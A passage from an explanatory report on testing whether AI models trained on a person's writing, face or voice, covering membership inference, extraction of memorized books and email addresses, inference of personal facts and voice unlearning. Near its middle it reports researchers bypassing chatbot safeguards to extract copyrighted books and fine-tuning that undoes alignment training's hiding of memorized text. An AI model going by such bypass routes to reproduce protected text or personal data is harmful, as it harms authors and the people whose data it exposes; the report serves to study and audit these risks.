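That 4% is the test's false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom the test correctly flags. AUC combines the two rates over all thresholds, including lenient ones that would accuse a large share of innocent developers. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should instead report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. They found that most earlier tests performed poorly by that standard.

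Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on emails by some Enron employees, and their test got an AUC of 0.88. However, at a false positive rate of 5%, it identified only 27.9% of the people whose emails were used, and at 1% only 4.4%. These percentages seem to come from a group of 68 people, half of the 136 senders in the collection, so 4.4% would be just three people. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but it is clearly low.

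Suppose 1,000 people test whether a model was trained on their data, and for 100 of them it was. With the 5% threshold, the test would correctly flag about 28 people and wrongly flag 45. With the 1% threshold, it would correctly flag about 4 and wrongly flag 9. In both cases, most of the resulting accusations would be false.

### Naming a face

An early test of whether a model was trained on photographs of a particular person used CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from this kind of model. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022), Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues gave CLIP models up to 30 photographs of a person and 1,000 possible names, and had them pick the best match for each photograph. They repeated this with 21 phrasings, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. If the name picked most often was the person's own for at least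 one phrasing, they concluded that the person was in the training data.

Researchers added captioned photographs of 100 actors to a collection of 2.8 million images and trained models on it, controlling how many photographs of each actor were included. They left out another 100 actors for comparison. With 75 photographs per person, the test identified more than 95% of the included actors and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the others. With 10 photographs per person, it identified about two in three of the included actors, and with one photograph, about one in four.

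The researchers also tested models trained on 400 million images from LAION. The largest model could name about three in five people whose names appeared in 25 to 50 captions. None of the models wrongly named anyone outside the data, but the researchers tested only eight such people because celebrities missing from such a large collection were hard to find. With so few people, the true error rate could still be as high as about 31%.

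Hintersdorf and colleagues also argue that a model is very unlikely to name someone by luck, because it would have to pick the right name out of 1,000 for many photographs. This calculation treats the photographs as independent, but they all show the same face, so a model that wrongly associates a certain look with a certain name may make the same mistake every time. The low error rate among the 100 actors is better evidence than this calculation.

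Recognizing a face seems to take far fewer training images than drawing it. The forerunner of Stable Diffusion, also trained on 400 million images, had an estimated imitation threshold of 626 images for celebrities. But the models and counting methods differ, and picking a name from a list is easier than producing a likeness.

### Speakers in recognition systems

Voice recognizers also reveal some of the people they were trained on, because they group those people's recordings more tightly, and separate them more clearly from other speakers', than they do for people outside the training data. *SLMIA-SR* (Chen, Zhang and Song, 2023) uses this difference to test whether a person's recordings were used in training. It uses 103 features to measure how tightly the person's recordings cluster and how far they lie from other people's. The tester builds an imitation of the target system and uses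 it to train a classifier to recognize which feature values indicate a training speaker.

With ten recordings of each person that were not in the training data, the test found an average of 10.2% of the training speakers at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Earlier methods had found no more than 2%. When the tester's system or data differed from the target's, the test still found more than 2% in the worst case. The test would miss most people whose voices a company had used, but under these laboratory conditions it would rarely flag someone whose voice had not been used.

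### Fine-tuned speech models

Speech generators are harder to test because they can imitate almost anyone from a recording. Cai and colleagues looked for a small advantage in imitating the people whose recordings were used for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three openly available models, CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2, on two collections of British and other English speech, VCTK and British Dialect. Each fine-tuning set had 3,000 or 5,000 recordings from fewer than 50 people.

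The researchers compared five ways of questioning a model and found that recitation worked best. In recitation, the tester gives the model a recording of the person as the reference sample, along with its transcript, and asks it to speak the same words. A model that trained on the person tends to come slightly closer to the original recording than one that did not. Supplying only part of the recording, or a noisy copy, weakened the test.

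To find out whether a model was trained on a person's voice, the tester needs a few recordings of her, which may or may not be in the training data. In the standard version, the tester has the model recite the words of three recordings, five times each. The tester joins the clips end to end to make the embeddings more stable, then uses a voice recognizer to score how similar the recitations are to the real recordings. If the score is above a threshold, the tester concludes that the person was in the training data.

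To test for one specific recording, the tester must have that recording. A speaker embedding is too coarse because it discards the details that distinguish one recording from another, such as the exact timing of a pause. Cai and colleagues instead compared very short slices of speech, after stretching the recitation to line up with the original. The tester must also know which public model the company started from and fine-tune a copy on other people's speech to learn what a match looks like.

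The test for whether a person's data was used in training had its lowest AUC, 0.841, for XTTS-v2 on VCTK, and was nearly perfect for CosyVoice2 and F5-TTS on British Dialect. The test for whether a particular recording was used had AUCs of about 0.80 to 0.90, and it could still distinguish training recordings from other recordings of the same people.

| Question | AUC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
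|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on this person? | 0.980 | 85.3% |
| Did the developer train on this recording? | 0.896 | 28.1% |

If 1,000 people used the first test and 100 of them were in the training data, it would correctly flag about 85 and wrongly flag 9. At the same false positive rate, the share of people in the training data that the test found rose from about 47% with one recording to about 95% with seven to nine. Varga has published far more than nine recordings, so she could easily run the test.

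The 1% figure needs some caution because each evaluation used only 50 speakers, including both members and non-members. That is too few to measure a 1% error rate by counting people, so the researchers must have drawn several sets of recordings from each speaker. Their figures show how the test behaves on many clips of a few dozen voices, but an unusual voice outside that group could produce more false alarms.

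CosyVoice2 seems to learn a person's voice and the details of a particular recording in different components. The first component chooses a sequence of sound codes, and the second turns the codes into sound. Fine-tuning only the second left the test for a person nearly as strong, while fine-tuning only the first cut its AUC to 0.728. The test for a recording showed the opposite pattern, with an AUC of 0.685 when only the second was fine-tuned and 0.818 when only the first was. A model could therefore retain a clear trace of Varga's voice but little trace of any one broadcast.

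A developer can also defeat these tests with differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any one item. When Cai and colleagues tried it, both tests fell to an AUC of 0.52 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, though the method usually lowers speech quality too. The model in this experiment had still been trained on the speakers, so a negative result can't show that a company left someone's voice out.

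### Why fine-tuning is the easy case

Each person's share of the data is much larger in fine-tuning than in original training. Kandpal and colleagues derived an upper limit on a person's expected score, assuming that the target and reference models fit their data perfectly:

*T̄* ≤ *α* · χ²

*α* is the person's share of the training data, and χ² measures how much her writing differs from everyone else's. Halving her share halves the limit. One employee might account for 1% of the data used to fine-tune a company's email assistant. Ten years of Varga's weekly columns would make up about one part in 2.7 million of a trillion-word training set.

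Their experiments fit this pattern. The test had an AUC of 0.88 for the few, distinctive Enron employees, 0.66 for news websites and 0.56 for thousands of Reddit users. In a separate experiment on news articles, the researchers made some sources easier to detect by adding an identical phrase to all their documents. With 100 documents per source, the AUC was 0.77, but with five it was close to chance.

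Habits that make a writer recognizable also make the test easier. In Reddit data, adding a repeated phrase of ten tokens (words or parts of words) to each user's text raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65. Using the same sign-off in every column might help Varga detect fine-tuning on her work.

Many companies fine-tune models that anyone can download, so a tester may be able to compare the fine-tuned model with the version before fine-tuning. For the original training of a large model, there is usually no earlier version to compare with. Fine-tuning also often repeats the same data several times, and it comes last, so later training has not weakened its traces. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that studies have consistently found fine-tuned models much more vulnerable to membership inference than pretrained ones.

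### The original training of language models

Tests on pretraining, a model's original training, may have given weak results because the tests themselves were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by giving LiRA nearly ideal conditions. They trained more than 4,000 reference models on random halves of collections of web text and used 128 of them for each test. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights.

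When the models trained once on a typical amount of data, AUCs ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Repetition raised the AUC considerably. One model had an AUC of 0.620 after training once on a full set of texts, and 0.744 after training twice on half of it. Another reached 0.797 after ten passes. Longer texts, and texts that came later in training, were usually easier to detect.

Even the strongest results contained many errors. Hayes and colleagues checked the 1,000 texts that the test most confidently placed in one model's training data and found that only 713 were there. Picking texts at random would have given about 500. The result for a text could also change with the order of the training data, so the same test might detect Varga's column in one version of a model and miss it in another.

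These models are tiny compared with the leading ones of 2026. Larger models were easier to test when the amount of data was fixed, but there was no steady trend when the data grew in proportion to the model, as developers usually arrange. An outside tester of a commercial model is in a much worse position than these researchers. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes the realistic case as having a single finished model and no ability to train others.

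Combining many items from one person should help, because random errors partly cancel out. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025), Hu, Li and colleagues tested models that answer questions about pictures. A simple test of single items had an AUC of 0.567, while their best methods exceeded 0.8 with sets of five. Combining items accounted for only part of the gain, because those methods also measured how the answers changed when the tester made the model's word choice more random. The data also came from a late stage of training, which makes it easier to detect.

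For pretraining data, Varga could combine hundreds of columns. That would reduce random errors but not correct a consistent bias. If her columns are easier to predict than those of the people she compares herself with, adding more of them would make a wrong result look more certain.

### Whether a test can prove use

Biased comparisons explain some apparent successes. Several studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 for pretraining data, but they used texts from before a model's cutoff date as members and later texts as non-members. The later texts mention newer events, so a test can separate the two groups by date without detecting whether the model was trained on them. Once researchers removed such differences, the tests often did little better than guessing.

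Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that the problem goes beyond badly chosen examples. To accuse a developer, Varga has to show that her result would be unlikely if the developer hadn't used her columns. The relevant false positive rate is

FPR = Pr [ *T*(*f*, *x*) is in the range that counts as a match | *f* trained without *x* ]

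Here *f* is the model, *x* is Varga's data and *T* is the test score. The probability covers all the models that the developer might have produced without her data. Measuring it requires training such models, which takes the rest of the training data, the exact procedure and a lot of money. Testing other columnists on the one existing model gives a different probability, because that model may by chance fit Varga unusually well even if it wasn't trained on her data.

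Using unpublished drafts for comparison doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign the published version a higher probability than one about Leo Osborne, because reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles in its training data mention Harry Potter. The same problem would arise, to a lesser degree, for a columnist whom other journalists quote.

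The overlap between texts also makes it harder to say what counts as a person's data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training set may overlap heavily with one inside it. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often wrongly flag data that closely resembles the training data. An accused developer could demonstrate these errors in court to discredit the tester. If the test is meant to show whether the developer used any of Varga's columns, confusing one of them with another wouldn't matter, but confusing her writing with that of a colleague with a similar style would.

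Zhang and colleagues do accept some forms of proof, including one based on random text. Suppose Varga's newspaper hides a random nine-digit number in the web page of each column. The tester mixes the real number with 999 new random ones and ranks them by the probability the model gives them. If the model didn't train on the real number, that number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. In general, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*N*, where *k* is the lowest rank that counts as a match and *N* is the number of candidates.

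This gives a reliable error rate without retraining the model, as long as the newspaper chose the number at random and nobody copied it elsewhere. The test may still detect nothing, because a number that appears once in a huge training set may leave no measurable trace. Many commercial services also don't reveal the probabilities needed for the ranking, and Varga can't add hidden numbers to columns that companies have already collected.

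Some old texts happen to contain suitable random strings. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses shortened web links, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes (random-looking codes that identify computer files). Anyone who knows how such strings are made can generate as many similar ones as needed for comparison. Two large public training sets each contain tens of thousands of these strings, even though the developers of one had filtered it heavily.

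The researchers combined the evidence from many identifiers and tested models whose training data is public. They report correctly detecting which collections of text the developers had used, with no false positives. This answers the statistical objection well, but the method suits a programmer whose code is full of hashes better than it suits a columnist. If other websites copied one of Varga's shortened links, the test could show that the model trained on the link, but not that it trained on her column. A face or voice has no random part that a tester could replace in this way.

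For most individuals, a positive result from a person-level test is a reason to ask the developer for its records, but it isn't proof on its own. The result is stronger evidence when the test is run on a speech model fine-tuned on a few dozen people than on a chatbot trained on much of the web.

### Membership and imitation

A membership test can work even when training on a person's data adds only a little to the model's likeness to them. When Cai and colleagues tested CosyVoice2, people in the fine-tuning data had higher similarity scores than people outside it, by an average of 0.034 for women and 0.041 for men. These differences were a small part of the total likeness, but they were enough for an accurate test.

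The table gives an example of each combination. The face examples use Stable Diffusion, prompted with the person's name. The voice example uses the copy of Voicebox that Kim and colleagues trained, given a 3-second clip.

| | The model can imitate the person | The model cannot imitate the person |
|---|---|---|
| **In the training data** | Samuel L. Jackson, whom the model drew recognizably | Cacee Cobb, whom the model drew poorly despite 706 training images |
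| **Not in the training data** | Speakers new to Voicebox, whose clones scored almost as high as real recordings of the same person | Celebrities with no images in the researchers' count, whom the model could hardly draw |

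## Recovering a person's words and personal facts from a model

A model that repeats a long, distinctive passage gives better evidence that it was trained on the text than a membership score does, because it is very unlikely to produce hundreds of an author's exact words by chance. But extracting a passage is much harder than computing a membership score, because models memorize only a small part of their training data. A company could have trained on every column by Ilse Varga, the invented columnist, without anyone being able to extract any of them. Personal facts are a separate problem because a model may recall them from training or infer them from something she wrote.

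### Asking a model to continue a passage

The standard memorization test uses a passage that the tester knows or suspects was in the training data. The tester gives the model the beginning, typically 50 tokens, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. One attempt gives only a crude answer, because models usually choose their words partly at random and may continue the same prompt in different ways. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability of an exact continuation:

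*p* = Pr(*w_1* | prompt) × Pr(*w_2* | prompt, *w_1*) × … × Pr(*w_50* | prompt, *w_1*, …, *w_49*)

The probability that a model reproduces a passage exactly is the product of its probabilities for each correct next token, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If every token in a 50-token passage has a 90% chance, the probability of getting them all right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But someone who tried 500 times would have about a 92% chance of seeing the exact passage at least once.

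Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if a model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it exactly, or at least one exact copy per 1,000 attempts on average. To score a whole book, they moved a 100-token window through it, ten characters at a time. The book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall in at least one continuation meeting the threshold. They tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download.

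Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. The developers trained all three models on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that contains both novels.

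| Model | Book | Coverage at *p* ≥ 1% | Coverage at *p* ≥ 10% | Coverage at *p* ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

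Knowing that a book was in the training data is little help in estimating how much of it a model has stored, and average memorization rates are no better a guide to one author's work. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, yet it could regenerate all of *Harry Potter* from the opening words with only small differences.

To check that passages couldn't reach the threshold by luck, the researchers ran the same test on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In one of these, a novel, every passage had a probability below one ten-trillionth of a percent, except the copyright notice and some well-known quotations.

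Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books. The model could still continue a few short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but these were quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A recovered passage shows that the model was trained on those words, but they may have come from somewhere other than the author's own publication.

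A failed test is weaker evidence, because the result depends on how much text the tester supplies. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Varga's columns are about 700 words long, so an 800-token prompt would leave only the closing lines to test.

### Counting matches across many outputs

In a continuation test, the tester gives the model part of the book. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested whether models would reproduce a book without being given any of its text. They prompted models with summaries of what happens in each passage, collected 100 outputs per summary and compared every output with the whole book.

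Their measure is book memorization coverage, or bmc@*k*:

bmc@*k* = (words of the book that lie in a matching run of at least *k* words) / (all words of the book)

A run is a series of consecutive words that appears in both the book and an output. The researchers remove phrases that also appear in the prompt, because the model could have copied them from there.

Suppose Varga's entire book is this 20-word sentence: "The ferry was late again and the harbour master blamed the fog although the fog had lifted before anyone woke." A model produces three outputs, and *k* is 5.

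| Output | Longest run shared with the book | Words covered |
|---|---|---|
| "The ferry was late again and nobody complained." | The ferry was late again and | 6 |
| "Then the harbour master blamed the weather." | the harbour master blamed the | 5 |
| "By noon the fog had lifted." | the fog had lifted | 0, because the run has only four words |

The outputs cover 11 of the 20 words, so bmc@5 is 55%. If the prompt had contained "the harbour master blamed the", those five words wouldn't count and the score would be 30%.

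The two covered runs are next to each other in the book, so they form a block of 11 words, although no output repeats more than six words in a row. The same happens with real books. For *The Hunger Games*, one model's outputs together covered a continuous block of 3,761 words, but the longest run in any single output was 467 words. A user needs the book to assemble the longer block, because without it they can't tell which pieces are genuine or how they fit together.

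Some five-word runs will match by chance, especially with so many outputs. Liu and colleagues estimated how often by comparing 30 books with outputs that models had written from summaries of unrelated books, and the average score was 11.1%. When they compared two unrelated books directly, the score was 0.9%.

### Books that come out after fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues tested 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. The unmodified GPT-4o scored 7.4% on average and never repeated more than 26 words in a row. Its average score was below the 11.1% that unrelated outputs reached, so its answers gave no evidence that it had stored the books.

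The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on other books to turn summaries into full passages. When the training books and the test book were by the same author, average coverage was 35%. When they trained the models only on Haruki Murakami's books and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors, the average was 49%. The highest scores were 92% for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 86% for *Twilight*, both from GPT-4o, and 85% for *Sapiens*, from Gemini.

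How much of a book the model reproduced depended mainly on the book itself, so the higher average for other authors doesn't mean that training on Murakami works better than training on the author being tested. The other authors' books included many bestsellers, and coverage was generally higher for books with more ratings on Goodreads (rank correlation 0.70). When the researchers replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors, the scores hardly changed.

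The likely explanation for the recovered text is that the models had stored it during their original training and fine-tuning made it easier to retrieve. The text can't have come from the fine-tuning data, because the test books weren't in it. The summaries don't seem to explain it either, because how closely they followed the original wording had almost no correlation with how much text the models reproduced.

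Liu and colleagues also tested which kinds of fine-tuning have this effect. Models fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, reproduced about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as models fine-tuned on Murakami did. Models fine-tuned on machine-written stories reproduced very little of it. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning has this effect when its data overlaps with the original training data, as Woolf's novels almost certainly do. But they ran this comparison on only one book, and the machine-written stories probably also differ from Woolf's novels in style. Fine-tuning on novels written by people and published after the models' original training ended would help show whether overlap or style explains the difference.

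Most of the coverage in the tests on other authors' books came from short runs of words. About 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and less than 6% were in runs of 50 or more, so these long runs covered only about 3% of a book on average.

GPT-4o scored 25% on Han Kang's *Human Acts*, more than twice the chance level, but the longest matching run in any one output was 15 words. This is weak evidence of memorization. The researchers measured the chance level with outputs about unrelated plots. A model that describes the same scenes with the same characters will probably match more short phrases, even if it has never seen the book. Similar scenes and characters can't explain the result for *Coraline*, where 69% of the book lay in matching runs of more than 50 words.

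### Repeated text and imitation

A recited chapter of *The Handmaid's Tale* would score very well on a test of authorship, but it isn't a new text in Atwood's style. Researchers studying style therefore have to search for copied text in the author's complete works as well as in the samples supplied with the prompt, because a fine-tuned model may repeat sentences that the user never supplied. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, about 40% of the copied passages of more than 20 words from the fine-tuned GPT-4o came from a different part of the book than the one the summary described. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write like Varga could publish her real sentences without noticing.

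### What a test of the released model can miss

After their original training, chatbots are trained further, partly to make them follow instructions and refuse some requests. Meta has published Llama 3.1 405B both before and after this stage, so Liu and colleagues could compare the two versions. Coverage was up to 92% in the earlier version but only 10.5% to 24.5% in the later one, depending on the book. Fine-tuning the later version on Murakami brought coverage back to between 50% and 80%, so the extra training had mostly hidden the text without removing it.

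If Varga asks a chatbot for her columns and doesn't get them, she has learned only that this version didn't reproduce them in response to those prompts. A better test would also fine-tune the model on somebody else's writing and ask again. A negative result would be more convincing, though different prompts or different fine-tuning might still recover some of her text. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but the test costs money and the company has to allow it.

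Filters can also hide what a model has memorized. Gemini often returned an empty answer with the book's title and a code indicating that it had blocked a recitation, which lowered some of its scores. Such a block suggests that the model was about to reproduce the text, but an unexplained refusal is not evidence of what is in the weights.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four commercial chatbots as users encountered them in August and September 2025. They counted only long runs of nearly identical text, so their measure is stricter than bmc@5. The most they extracted of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

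The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect its safeguards more than how much it memorized. The results are also specific to these experiments and to models that have since been replaced, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against using them to rank the companies.

*Harry Potter* is an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tested eleven copyrighted books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. The risk for a regional columnist is probably much lower than for a bestselling novelist, unless many websites have reprinted one of her columns.

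The language she writes in might also affect how much of her text can be extracted. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, fine-tuned small models on medical sentences in four languages and prompted them with five words at a time. They extracted fewer than 1,000 different passages in English but more than 8,000 in Italian. However, they started from a different model for each language, so the gap may have little to do with the languages themselves.

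### Photographs

Image generators can also reproduce training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption. They found 109 near-copies of training images, more than half of them photographs of a recognizable person. Most of the copied images had appeared in the training data at least 100 times.

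*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why such copies are rare. It reports that image generators learn to make good new images well before they start to copy training images, and that copying starts later when the training set is larger. Repeated images weaken this protection because the model trains on them far more often than on the rest.

Many copies of one photograph of a person therefore affect a model differently from many different photographs of that person. If hundreds of websites used the same publicity portrait of Varga, a model might reproduce that portrait but still be unable to draw her from another angle.

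### Contact details and other recalled facts

Personal facts are often short, which makes them easier to repeat than a page of prose. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether Pythia models would repeat 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) from the Pile, the public collection of text used to train the models. They gave the model up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each item in the original document and checked whether the model continued with the exact address or number.

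The largest model in the study, with 6.9 billion weights, repeated 13.6% of the items exactly, while the smallest, with 160 million, repeated 2.7%. The counts in the table are calculated from the study's percentages.

| Type of item | Number tested | Repeated by the smallest model | Repeated by the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 5 | 42 |
| IP addresses | 127 | 6 | 18 |
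| US phone numbers | 61 | 1 | 2 |
| US phone numbers with country code | 81 | 1 | 4 |

All the models trained on the same data, so the difference between them comes from their size. They repeated phone numbers too rarely for the study to show whether larger models do so more often.

The model may have guessed some of the email addresses, since it can often construct a plausible one when the preceding text gives a person's name and employer. Running the same test on addresses that were not in the training data would show how many it guesses correctly. The 13.6% also applies to someone who already has the text around the item, who can probably find the address in the same document. Still, the researchers estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, so recalling even 1% would mean 126,000 addresses.

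A more realistic worry for Varga is that a stranger types in her name and asks where she lives. Checking whether the answer is right isn't enough to measure this risk, because her surname may suggest a country, and a model that guesses the country's capital will often be correct. Suppose a chatbot names her home town correctly in 12 out of 20 attempts. If it also names that town in 10 out of 20 attempts for invented women with similar names, most of its success is guesswork. If it never names the town for the invented women, it has probably learned something about her.

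The tester must also switch off web search, because otherwise the chatbot can look her up and its answer won't show what the model's weights contain. If a recalled fact came from someone else's text about her, deleting her columns from the training data would not remove it.

### Facts inferred from a person's writing

A model can sometimes work out a personal fact that appears nowhere in its training data. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues asked language models to guess attributes such as location, age and occupation from comments by 520 Reddit users. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time. In one example, a person complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The model can guess the city from that detail without knowing anything else about the writer.

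Much simpler software can pick up some of these clues. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) turned more than a million Reddit comments into embeddings and trained basic classifiers to predict what users had stated about themselves elsewhere on the site. Gender, country and age group were easiest to predict, and personality type was harder.

The effect is modest, though. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of people the classifier assigns to a group who belong there with the share of the group's members it finds. They averaged this score over the groups and subtracted the score of a rule that always picks the most common group. The gain was about 0.25 for gender and country, 0.24 for age and 0.20 to 0.23 for personality traits.

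Measuring gains against a baseline that always picks the same group makes the classifiers look better than they are. With two groups of equal size, that baseline has an average F1 score of 0.33, while random guessing scores about 0.50, a gain of 0.17. A gain of 0.25 means a score of 0.58. Agarwalla and Sayer had also chosen the online communities and traits that looked most promising in earlier runs, and some users stated their gender in a comment.

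The result concerns weak classifiers that read one comment at a time, so a modern language model might infer more from someone's collected writing. Ten years of Varga's weekly columns, about 360,000 words, might mention the weather, a local bus route or her children's school holidays, and a model could combine these clues.

Removing Varga's data from the training set can't prevent a model from inferring her city from a column the user supplies. A model retrained from scratch without her columns would still have learned what a hook turn is from other text. The developer could make the model refuse such requests, or Varga could take the clues out of her writing. Making the model unable to infer her city would mean removing general knowledge about the city, which thousands of other people have written about.

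To check whether a company has removed a person's data from a model, a tester should give the model the person's name and none of their writing. If the tester pastes in one of Varga's columns, for example, the model may infer where she lives from the text, so its answer is not evidence that it still holds her data.

Facts that a model recalls or infers about a person can make an impersonation more convincing, though they aren't themselves a likeness. A fraudster with a poor clone of a woman's voice might still persuade her brother to send money by mentioning her street and the trip she wrote about last week. Asking a personal question would protect him only if the fraudster couldn't find or guess the answer.

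## Removing a voice from a speech model and checking the result

Suppose Ilse Varga, the invented radio presenter, asks a company to remove her voice from its speech model. Exact retraining, which means deleting her recordings and training the model again from scratch, may only slightly reduce the model's ability to imitate her, even though it seems the most thorough response. When Kim and colleagues retrained Voicebox without the recordings of ten people, about 20 minutes of speech each, similarity to their voices fell only from 0.708 to 0.687.

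### Why deleting the recordings doesn't remove the voice

Deleting Varga's recordings doesn't remove the user's sample, which supplies the voice, or the model's general ability to imitate samples, which it learned from thousands of other speakers.

Unlearning research normally treats the retrained model as the ideal result, as in Sarwar and colleagues' definition. By that standard, Kim and colleagues' retrained model had forgotten the ten people perfectly, yet it could still imitate any of their voices well enough for a fraudulent phone call.

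Researchers who want to prevent such calls therefore try to suppress the model's ability to imitate particular people. This conflicts with the usual goal of making the model behave as if it had never trained on those people, because a model that had never trained on Varga would still clone her voice about as well as it clones anyone else's.

The model must also learn which voice to refuse. Methods that change the weights require the developer to train the model on Varga's recordings, even if they weren't in the original data. Kim and colleagues did this for one speaker from outside the training data and lowered the similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. As a side effect, anyone with a clip of a suppressed voice might notice that the model handles it oddly and guess that the person had asked for removal.

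### Training a model to answer in a random voice

Kim and colleagues call their main method Teacher-Guided Unlearning. It uses two copies of the finished model, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that the researchers train. The people the student should stop imitating are the forget set, and everyone else is the retain set. The training works as follows:

1. The researchers take a recording of someone in the forget set, along with its transcript.
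2. They give the teacher only the transcript. Without a sample to follow, it reads the text in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from, so the voice changes each time.
3. They give the student both the recording and the transcript, and train it to produce the teacher's version.
4. They mix in recordings of people in the retain set, for whom the student practises ordinary cloning.

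The random voice serves a purpose. If the model simply raised Varga's pitch by a fixed amount, a fraudster could lower it again.

The table compares this method with several others. The "other speakers" are people outside the training data, whose voices the model should still be able to clone.

| Method | Similarity to the ten forgotten speakers | Similarity to other speakers | Word error rate for forgotten speakers |
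|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Exact retraining | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Further training on the retain set only | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% |
| Reversing the training on the forget set | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| Pushing outputs for the forget set away from the original model's | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Using a real recording of someone else as the target | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
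| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

Teacher-Guided Unlearning gave the lowest similarity to the forgotten speakers, averaging about 0.17, and hardly affected the model's imitation of other speakers. About a quarter of pairs of real recordings by different people score higher than that, so the average output resembled the forgotten person no more than some strangers do.

Training the model to push its outputs away from the original model's gave almost the same similarity, 0.179, but nearly half the words were wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to produce noise. Noise doesn't resemble anyone's voice, so a low similarity score is evidence of successful removal only if the speech is still intelligible.

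Listeners' ratings agreed with the scores for Teacher-Guided Unlearning. Before the removal, the 25 participants rated the forgotten speakers' clones 4.44 out of 5 for similarity to the sample, and after it they rated them 1.28. The first rating is essential because listeners often reject ordinary clones too. In *VIPBench* (2026), a collection of judgments by 1,290 listeners, people who heard someone's real voice and its clone thought 41% of the time that two different speakers were talking. If listeners rejected half of the clones after a removal, much of that could be ordinary cloning failure.

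### Measuring whether the new voice is random

Kim and colleagues also wanted to check that the student's answers didn't settle into a recognizable pattern. Their measure, spk-ZRF, compares two readings of each text. One comes from the student, which has the person's sample, and the other comes from the original model with no sample. A voice recognizer turns both readings into embeddings, and a standard function called softmax converts each embedding into a list of positive numbers that add up to 1. The score is

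spk-ZRF = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ JSD(*P_i*, *Q_i*)

*P_i* and *Q_i* are the two lists for text *i*, and *n* is the number of texts. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the lists are identical and grows the more they differ. A score near 1 therefore means the student's voice is close to a random one.

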